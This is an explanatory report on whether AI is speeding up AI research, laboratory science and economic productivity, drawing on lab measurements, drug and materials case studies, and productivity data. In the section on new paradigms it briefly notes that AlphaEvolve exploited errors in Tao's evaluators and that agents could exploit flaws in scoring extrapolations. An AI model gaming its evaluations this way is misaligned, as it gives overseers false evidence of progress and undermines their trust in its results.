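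Computing costs are also high. OpenAI's median researcher used over $600 of AI a day in August, at the prices charged to outside customers, and $2,400 a day by the November report. Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, enough to pay for another researcher at many laboratories. However, OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models.

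### Google DeepMind's measurements

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning no clear speed-up in the research process as a whole. Agents had automated some parts of it, but people were still involved. Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

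This was not because Google had been slow to use AI. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), AI accounted for 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes in September. But only 11.9% of requests to merge code counted as fully autonomous, and those could still include up to two rounds of human instruction. For the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the agent several times or rewrote important parts themselves. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research.

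The two companies' results are compatible because OpenAI measured how often agents finish particular tasks, while Google asked whether its models were improving faster overall. An agent could complete half of all short tasks without making the next model arrive sooner, if researchers were waiting for a training run or trying to decide what to do next. OpenAI also warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its figures, though it thought agents were speeding up research meaningfully.

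Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, sounded more enthusiastic a month later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the remark to the Financial Times.

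The situation may have changed since the October report, because Google released more Gemini 4 models after Argon. But the term was also being used loosely. The News International used it to describe AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors, which Google was already doing when it found no significant speed-up. More frequent releases don't prove that models are improving faster either, since a company can release several versions of one advance. Without a new measurement to compare with October's, Kavukcuoglu's remark is weaker evidence than Google's report.

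### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Tworek hopes to cut the time for an experiment from a month to a day, which is a 30-fold gain. If running experiments is 80% of the work, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.8/30 = 0.227 of the original time, so research as a whole becomes about 4.4 times faster, not 30 times. The same formula gives these results for other shares:

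| Share of work made faster | 3 times faster | 30 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 12.2 | 20 |

In the 80% case, the work that agents did not speed up, such as choosing questions and interpreting results, rises from 20% to 88% of the researchers' time. Making experiments instantaneous would then raise the overall speed-up only from 4.4 to 5, while halving the time spent on the remaining work would instead raise it to 7.9. OpenAI similarly wrote that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

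Amdahl's formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If experiments become easy to run, they may test a hundred designs instead of spending a week deciding which one to test. AlphaEvolve replaces thought with trial and error in this way, and a laboratory that did the same could speed up by more than the formula's limit. However, it would need more computing power, and researchers usually learn less from the hundredth experiment than from the first. Agents also can't shorten a training run just by writing its code faster.

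### Whether the loop would accelerate

People who expect an intelligence explosion think each generation of AI will produce the next one sooner. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, and each new one makes research 1.5 times faster. If every improvement needs the same amount of work, the later generations take 8 months, 5.3 months, 3.6 months and so on. Progress would be explosive because any number of generations would fit within 36 months.

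But the easiest improvements tend to come first. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the extra work cancels out the researchers' added speed, and every generation takes 12 months. If the work doubles each time, the generations take 12, 16 and then 21 months, so progress slows down even though the researchers are getting faster. 虎嗅网 considers a slowdown more likely, and expects rapid gains to level off in an S-shaped curve. Nobody has measured the growth in speed and difficulty well enough to be sure. Google's steady index suggests that, up to October, faster coding had at most kept pace with the growing difficulty.

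Some delays also stay the same no matter how capable the AI is. If training a large model takes three months, each new generation of models will take at least that long. New data centres take years to build.

Governments could impose a delay between generations of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked the US Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one. With a three-month training run, each generation would then take at least five months, provided the company couldn't make progress with other models in the meantime.

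In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model's hacking abilities might be critically dangerous. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. Researchers had found other uses for most of the freed computing power, so a rule that covered only the newest model might redirect research more than slow it.

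### Can agents leave the current paradigm?

Faster research within the current paradigm wouldn't necessarily produce a new one. Marblestone raised the possibility that models would invent their successors, but he doesn't expect it to happen soon. He thinks it will be too hard for them to "go outside [the current] paradigm".

Tworek is more optimistic, but his forecast is less definite than the headline of the interview that 许 published. In the transcript, he roughly estimates that people will keep playing an important role for at least two more years. In the headline, this minimum becomes a deadline: human researchers have two years left, after which AI will handle everything from forming hypotheses to testing them.

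Tworek said that agents carry out clear instructions very well, but that their ideas are usually of low quality and tend to get worse as they become more varied. He thinks no current model understands the subject as deeply as a person who has studied it for ten years. Core Automation therefore relies on people for most of its ideas. This gap might close within two years. Agents' success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, though that measures how well they carry out assigned tasks rather than how well they decide what is worth trying.

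In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, September 2026), three researchers discussed what might prevent rapid self-improvement. Patel asked them to suppose that superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036 and to name the most likely technical reason. They were therefore looking for the best case against a takeoff, not necessarily predicting whether one would happen.

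Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, described a possible scenario in which continual learning remains unsolved and models master everything that people turn into a benchmark or training environment but do badly elsewhere. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some skills that carry over to new tasks.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, expected the models' weakest areas to hold back the rest, especially their judgement and their ability to check their own work. AlphaEvolve makes progress even when most of its proposals are bad, because a separate program picks out the good ones. If a model had to choose among its own proposals and judged them badly, the loop could run for a long time without improving anything. Schulman also said that people repeatedly greet a new model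 as AGI and find it rather dumb a month later. He said a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher a hundred times more productive, which is much the same point as Amdahl's.

Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, thought the answer depends on how far today's transformers with reinforcement learning are from the best learner that could run on a chip. If an agent became even slightly better than every human researcher, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies, but they would have to share the same computers. Many people overlook this limit when they assume the copies could overcome any bottleneck. If a laboratory has 100,000 processors and 1,000 researchers, each researcher can use 100 processors. With a million artificial researchers, each would have a tenth of a processor. The laboratory would have far more ideas but no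 more capacity to test them, so the gain would depend on how well the agents could predict which ideas were worth testing.

AI systems have already made discoveries that helped replace human designs. A program by Oh, Silver and colleagues found a reinforcement learning rule that beat the ones people had written, and Claude found the core of a new 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. Both results are good reasons to doubt that models can only make small adjustments to what people give them. Both could also be checked reliably, though, because a program could score the learning rule in games and Lean could verify the proof.

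A replacement for the transformer is harder to score. A small test can miss a design whose advantage grows with scale, and training every candidate at full size would cost far too much. An evaluator like AlphaEvolve's could train each candidate at several small sizes and extrapolate its performance at full size. But this would reward agents for designs that exploit errors in the extrapolation, much as AlphaEvolve exploited errors in Tao's evaluators.

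A design that keeps learning after release would be even harder to evaluate, because its main benefit might appear only after months of use. Even if an agent proposed the design, the laboratory would have to wait to find out whether it retained its old skills. This delay affects human and AI researchers alike, but it favours whoever can choose promising designs with few experiments, which for now seems to be experienced people. They may use agents to test their own ideas and find a successor to the current paradigm before any agent can find one alone.

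## Laboratory science: drugs, materials and automated experiments

A computer scientist can test a new network using only processors, but a biologist has to grow cells and a drug company has to find patients. If the physical sciences can advance only as fast as this work gets done, a better AI method may not speed them up much. DeepMind's AlphaFold, the best-known success of AI in these fields, avoided the problem by learning from experiments that others had already done.

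### AlphaFold and its data

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory, often by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids:

1. It searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences.
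2. It looks for positions that changed together. If position 10 switched from a positive to a negative charge in some species, and position 80 switched the opposite way in the same species, the two positions probably touch.
3. A network that uses attention, as transformers do, combines these clues into estimates for every pair of positions.
4. The last part of the network places the atoms in space, and the program runs the result through the network again to refine it.

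In a blind contest that year, competitors had to predict protein shapes that laboratories had determined but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is comparable to experimental accuracy. DeepMind later released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. These predictions show a protein's usual shape, but a drug company still has to find out whether blocking the protein helps a patient.

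AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that scientists started in 1971 with seven. At a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, repeating those experiments would cost about $17 billion. The archive also uses one standard format. In 凤凰网科技's *四位科学家WAIC共识* (2026), Lei Bo, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, says neuroscience has no equivalent of AlphaFold because its laboratories record data in different ways. He adds that scientists may even draw opposite conclusions from the same dataset.

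The method mattered too. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored just under 60 on the hardest proteins in 2018, and the 2020 version scored 87 using mostly the same archive. A better network design therefore brought a large gain without new experiments, but only because experimenters had spent decades building the archive.

### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Median survival after diagnosis is about two to four years.

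Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both a protein target and a molecule to act on it. The company reports that its software combined measurements from scarred tissue with biological networks, papers and patents, and ranked an enzyme called TNIK first among targets of its type (Insilico Medicine, 2026). A second program generated molecules to fit the enzyme. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the molecules had to form hydrogen bonds with one part of TNIK and fill a deep pocket with a water-repelling group.

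*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing the drug. Insilico says early-stage work usually takes 2.5 to 4 years. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said the company identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so the project began three years before ChatGPT. At the same pace, a drug project that started today with a new AI method would reach Phase 3 in about 2033.

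After a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested rentosertib in 71 patients in China. They randomly assigned the patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was taking what. The main purpose of this Phase 2a trial was to check safety. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) adds the counts of serious events:

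| Group | Patients | With any adverse event | With a serious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 13 | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 15 | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 15 | 7 |

Xu and colleagues judged that serious events caused by the treatment were rare and similar across groups. Liver damage and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

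The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by 98 ml on average in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 11 to 186) and fell by 20 ml with the placebo (−116 to 76). A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference of 119 ml, with a range of about −10 to +250 ml. The range just includes zero, and the comparison uses the best of three doses, so the result is promising but could be due to chance.

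Several drugs for this disease looked promising at first but failed in later trials. Pamrevlumab slowed the loss of lung function in a trial of 103 patients, then failed in a Phase 3 trial of 356 in 2023. Drugs that weren't designed by AI have also shown early gains. HCPLive (2025) reports that taladegib, which Eli Lilly originally developed as a cancer drug, significantly improved lung function. According to AJMC, AI-discovered drugs have so far failed in Phase 2 about as often as others.

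Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico Medicine skipped the larger Phase 2b trial and went directly to Phase 3 in China. The company announced the start of the Phase 3 programme on July 7, 2026, and planned to enrol the first patient that September. The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each. Proffitt reports that the company expects to enrol the last patient by November 2028, have initial results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030, about four years after the planned first enrolment. Zhavoronkov told reporters that AI speeds up the work before a candidate is chosen, but that after that the company moves at the same pace as everyone else.

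### GNoME, A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

AI should show results sooner in materials science than in drug development, because a new material needs no clinical trial. In November 2023 DeepMind published GNoME, a system that searches for stable crystals. A compound is stable if no mixture of other substances made from the same atoms has lower energy. Suppose the elements A and B have zero energy, and the known compound AB has −1.0 electronvolts per atom. A proposed compound with three B atoms for each A must have lower energy than a mixture of AB and leftover B, which averages −0.5 electronvolts per atom. At −0.6 it would be stable, but at −0.4 it would tend to break down into the mixture.

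DeepMind's GNoME used a neural network to estimate the energies of many candidate crystals. A slower physics calculation then checked the promising ones, and the network was trained further on the results. The share of proposed structures that passed the check rose from under 6% to over 80%. DeepMind reported 2.2 million new structures and identified the 380,000 most stable, compared with about 48,000 stable crystals known before.

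These were predictions, and nobody had made most of the materials. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce to use. DeepMind stood by its claims and said other laboratories had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. That supports the predictions of stability but doesn't show that the materials are useful, because a stable crystal may have no useful properties.

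A-Lab, at Berkeley, tried to make such compounds. Models trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the product from its X-ray pattern. If a recipe failed, another program picked a different one. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

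Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues replied in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that in about two thirds of the claimed successes, the predicted compound had two kinds of metal atom in separate, regular positions, while the real product was probably a known compound with the metals mixed at random. The X-ray patterns of the two structures can differ by only a few faint peaks, which the software could miss.

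The A-Lab team conceded part of this. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The published title now says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The team removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and rechecked the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. Without the removed compound, the success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%, down from 71%.

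A-Lab still made about two confirmed compounds a day, which is good evidence that robots can speed up synthesis but poor evidence of discovery as defined earlier, which requires a result nobody had published before.

In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT reported that scientists in a company laboratory discovered 44% more materials when they had an AI tool. The paper is not evidence of any gain, because MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

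### Yaghi's crystals

Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, designs porous crystals that can capture water or carbon dioxide from air. One family, covalent organic frameworks, consists of organic molecules linked in a regular pattern. Under the wrong conditions the molecules link up in a disordered way, so a chemist may need hundreds of attempts to find a suitable mix of solvents and catalysts.

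Yu, Jiang and He (2026), in *AI agents for MOFs and COFs discovery*, describe the closed loop that Yaghi's group used:

1. An agent built on GPT-4o collected conditions from published papers and helped define a range to test.
2. A robotic platform tried a batch of conditions.
3. X-ray measurements gave each product a score for how crystalline it was.
4. The scores guided the choice of the next batch.

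For one known material, the best score was about 350% higher than in earlier reports. The group also made a new material, COF-2000, after four batches. Yaghi told a forum in Shanghai that the model proposed 96 sets of conditions and the work took less than a month, whereas trial and error often takes years (张, 2026, *科研范式因时而变*). Nobody ran a trial-and-error search for comparison, so the time it would have taken is an estimate.

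GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026 and didn't reason at length before answering, so its role in this success suggests that the robots and the quick measurement contributed at least as much as the quality of the AI. The loop optimised only crystallinity, although a useful material also has to be stable and have accessible pores. People set the goal, handled problems and checked the chemistry. The published study didn't fully explain how the scores determined the next batch.

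Other laboratories use a more explicit rule, Bayesian optimisation. A program fits a model to the results so far and uses it to predict a score for each untried condition, with an uncertainty. It then picks the condition with the highest total of predicted score plus uncertainty. If one condition is predicted to score 60, give or take 5, and another 50, give or take 20, the program tries the second, because its total is 70 rather than 65. Yu and colleagues describe a system called ChemAgents that tested 100 random catalyst compositions by robot and then used Bayesian optimisation to search 553,401 possibilities.

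The start-ups Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences want to run such loops at a much larger scale. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on both GNoME and A-Lab, founded Periodic in 2025 with Liam Fedus, a former head of research at OpenAI, and raised $300 million. In their launch announcement, they argued that laboratories can supply data that exists nowhere else, including the results of failed experiments. They named better superconductors as a goal but presented no experimental results. Lila's early claims were more specific. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that two of its scientists, working with AI, had found a catalyst for making hydrogen in four months, a search that might normally take years. As with Yaghi's crystals, the speedup is measured against an estimate of how long the search would have taken without AI. A fair test would give a second team the same robots and budget but no AI.

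### The cost of a success

If a test costs c and succeeds with probability p, a researcher needs 1/p tests on average to get one success, which therefore costs

c / p

In 金 (2026), *为什么AI还不会科学发现？*, the founder of the Chinese protein-design company Matwings says its platform raises a sample's chance of success from 1% to 30%. At $1,000 a test, the average cost per success would fall from $100,000 to about $3,300. These are the company's figures for its own product, but the arithmetic shows how much good predictions can save when tests are expensive.

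It also shows that even perfect predictions would only cut the cost from $3,300 to $1,000, the price of a single test. Cutting it further would require cheaper experiments, and AI can help with those too. Wanli Ouyang's team in Hong Kong and Shenzhen has built an agent that operates laboratory instruments through their ordinary software. 凤凰网科技 reports that on some tasks of adjusting an X-ray scanner, the share the agent completed alone rose from about 33% to over 80%.

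For a drug, the main problem is time. Rentosertib's schedule, using the dates that Proffitt gives and a planned first enrolment in September 2026, looks like this:

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| From target to drug candidate | 1.5 |
| Animal tests, Phases 1 and 2a, and preparation | 5.25 |
| Enrolling patients in Phase 3 | 2.2 |
| Following the last patient and analysing the results | 1.1 |
| Application and approval | 0.75 |
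| Total | 10.8 |

The first stage usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, and AI shortened it by between one and 2.5 years. A method that made this stage instantaneous would save another year and a half, or 14% of the total. Raising p from 1% to 30% in the laboratory does not shorten the 52 weeks for which each patient has to take the drug.

Better predictions could still make trials more productive. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI doubled that rate, companies would spend about half as much on trials per approved drug, though each drug would take as long as before.

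A more effective drug could also have a shorter trial. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a trial of a drug that worked twice as well would need 80 patients instead of 320. Enrolling them at the same pace would take six or seven months instead of 26. But a small trial can miss dangerous side effects, so regulators would have good reason to ask for the larger one. If half the patients receive the drug, a side effect that affects one person in 100 has an 80% chance of appearing at least once in a trial of 320, but only a 33% chance in a trial of 80.

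### Learning from slow and noisy results

The review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and four co-authors, 2026) argues that AI for biomedicine needs to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. In mathematics, a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best because each one is easy to check, but in biology each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

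Noise is a serious problem for an agent that learns from its own results. Suppose ten of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and a test detects 90% of those but also wrongly passes 5% of the rest. It will pass nine good candidates and about 50 bad ones, and an agent that treated all 59 as working would learn mostly from false positives. Repeating the test on the 59 would leave eight good candidates and two or three bad ones. But repetition helps only if the errors are random. If software always mistakes a disordered crystal for an ordered one, as critics said of A-Lab, repeating the analysis won't correct the error.

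*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, warns that one such mistake may be enough to make a loop go wrong, because later runs treat whatever enters its records as established. The survey identified nine systems that closed the loop from hypothesis to result. Outsiders had validated only one of them through physical experiments, a 2020 materials system called CAMEO with no language model.

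Early evidence suggests that language-model agents can handle these loops. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes agents that design aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold and bind to a chosen target. The usual method screens at least ten trillion random strands, whereas the agents tested about 1,000 designed strands per round and received results for the failures as well as the successes. When a check against several targets showed that their strands were binding to the wrong ones, the agents found the cause in the raw data and switched to other structures. The team chose DNA partly because testing it is easier than making and testing proteins, so the approach would be slower in much of biology.

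Several proposed methods address parts of the problem. Sutskever's goal of better generalisation is the most relevant, since an agent that learned more from each result would need fewer tests. Continual learning would let an agent carry lessons through a months-long project, but written notes might be enough. Zitnik and her co-authors suggest that AI should keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists choose the experiments.

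Temporal-difference learning was designed for delayed rewards. An agent could estimate a patient's one-year result from their lung function at 12 weeks, and learn from that estimate. But early measurements can mislead, as pamrevlumab's Phase 2 results did. World models could replace some experiments with simulations. Zitnik Lab's *Artificial Intelligence for Science and Medicine* lists a September 2026 paper in Cell on models that simulate how biological systems respond to interventions. These models still depend on experimental data.

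Better records would help both current and new methods, because even a model that learns efficiently can't learn which impurity ruined an experiment if nobody wrote it down. *Data Management and Analysis of Metal–Organic Framework Synthesis Using Data Models* reanalyses 183 attempts to make one porous crystal, many of them failures that an earlier paper had left out. For zeolites, a family of porous minerals, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Understanding Fundamental Principles of Catalysis* describes published recipes as sparse, inconsistent and sensitive to impurities.

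### What scientists choose to study

AI may also change which experiments scientists run. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans studied 41.3 million natural science papers for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted work was 4.6% narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. The team thinks this is because AI draws people towards questions that already have plenty of data.

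The comparison can't fully separate the effect of AI from differences between scientists who adopt it and those who don't. Most of the papers also predate today's agents, and a narrowing of 4.6% is small. Still, the explanation fits the cases here, since AlphaFold succeeded in a field that already had a data archive, and Yaghi's loop optimized the one property its X-ray machine could measure.

AlphaFold also provides evidence of the opposite effect. According to an Innovation Growth Lab analysis that Google DeepMind cited in 2025, researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and these were more likely to differ from known ones. Experimenters have more reason to study unusual proteins when a program can predict the ordinary ones.

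Yaghi thinks that choosing which materials to make is becoming the hard part, because AI can propose far more than anyone can make. He wants a "science of selection" to study which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, likewise expect people to remain central to framing problems and judging results. An agent that is rewarded only for quick successes will tend to choose safe experiments, as a scientist on a short contract might. To find surprises, a laboratory would have to reserve some of its robots' time for experiments that its best model predicts will fail.

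## Productivity in firms and in national economies

Most people who use AI at work want to finish a report or fix a program sooner, and their employers want more work for the same money. Models have improved enormously since 2023, so if better AI reliably increased output, companies and national statisticians should have begun to notice. Their findings so far are a guide to what another large improvement might bring.

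### Trials with programmers and other workers

The best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The 16 programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and their 246 tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When it was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

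Those tools are long out of date, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed still matters because much of the evidence on AI and productivity consists of people's own estimates.

METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time spent on tasks by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

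If AI halves the time a programmer needs for four of ten two-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 20% of the programmer's time. But if the programmer keeps those four tasks out of a trial, the trial will find no saving. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the experiment's data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The speed-up might have been larger on the tasks they held back.

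A newer design avoids much of this problem by giving everybody AI and the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The result concerns one task, which a program can score, so it resembles the tasks on which developers train their models. The speed-up also counts only active human time, and a firm would have to pay for the computation.

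Studies of other jobs found gains with much weaker models. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang had professionals do short writing tasks, and those given ChatGPT took 40% less time and wrote better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Workers who had the assistant resolved about 14% more problems an hour. Beginners improved most, and the most experienced workers hardly improved.

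The people in METR's first group were also experts, who knew things about their projects that the model didn't. If that is why AI helped them so little, a model that learned on the job should help experts more than today's models do. But an eight-hour trial could hardly detect this advantage.

Surveys give much larger numbers. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial.

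### What firms report

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share using it to produce goods and services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the figure. On the new question, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use was much higher among firms with at least 250 employees, at 40.7% in the October data charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

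These figures don't distinguish a business that used a chatbot once from one that reorganised itself around AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries about AI's effects. It found that 69% of firms used AI, a higher share than in the Census, probably because the two surveys reach different kinds of firm. Yet nine in ten executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. The executives predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

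The consultancy McKinsey surveyed a more international sample of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, according to Benaich (2026) in *AI adoption in 2026*. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that 80% of them said AI had made them personally more productive. But only 37% said it had affected their organisation's operating profit at all, about the same as a year earlier. The share who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant also stayed at about 6%.

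The 80% may be too high, since METR's programmers felt faster even though they were slower. But the 37% may understate the effect. If every law firm can draft contracts in half the time, competition will push down the price of a contract. Clients then benefit, and the firms' productivity rises while their profits stay the same. Firms can also waste the time they save, for instance if an employee finishes a report early and then waits two days for a manager to approve it. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said the running costs of AI were limiting how much they used it.

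### Data centres and national productivity

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated December 8. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The third quarter alone grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but one quarter's figure is a poor guide to the trend. Output per hour in manufacturing fell slightly over the year, so advanced factory robots can't explain the overall increase.

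The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), dates the faster productivity growth from mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out. He therefore doubts that AI started it, though he thinks AI may be contributing now. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) also conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far.

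If AI were responsible, the industries that use it most should have sped up most. Syverson found this pattern, but it was too weak to rule out chance. It became more than twice as strong when he left out retail, which uses little AI and sped up a lot. He acknowledges that dropping an inconvenient industry is risky. Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026) reports another objection, from Ernie Tedeschi of the payments company Stripe. He found that the industries that use the most AI were already growing faster before the pandemic, when good language models were not yet in wide use.

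Tedeschi also found that total factor productivity has hardly changed, because much of the extra output comes from running existing factories and servers for longer. But Syverson writes that total factor productivity shows the same pattern as output per hour. Tedeschi and Syverson compare different periods and may also treat longer running hours differently. Economists who don't correct for those hours will count the extra output as a productivity gain.

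Some economists find that AI raises productivity. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*, Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels use the official accounts for each industry to study its effect. In their main model, AI appears to raise productivity and save inputs, but the result was less robust when they changed their assumption about when AI had spread. Brynjolfsson is more confident. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports his view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that firms are beginning to benefit from their earlier investments.

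Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how much building data centres has added to output, apart from any gain in productivity. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that went on imports, which GDP does not count, so the building boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman, in *What If?*, warns that the model tends to show small responses and may understate such effects.

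These estimates exclude any productivity gain from using AI. Furman calls the signs of such a gain "debatable and not large", and in 第一财经's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026) he guesses that AI has added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Growth of 2.3% a year instead of 1.5% adds up to more than five points over that time, so AI would account for roughly a tenth of the improvement. The article also quotes the economist Ilian Mihov, who sees no AI miracle in the data and calculates that total factor productivity fell in 2026.

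### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated how large the effect ought to be. His formula is

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

where each task counts in proportion to its share of the economy. If AI saves a tenth of the cost of tasks that make up a twentieth of the economy, it frees 0.5% of the country's resources for other uses.

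In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", Daron Acemoglu starts from two estimates: AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years. Together these give 4.6% of all tasks. He puts the saving in labour costs at 27%, the average of 40% in a writing experiment and 14% in a study of customer support. Labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66% over ten years.

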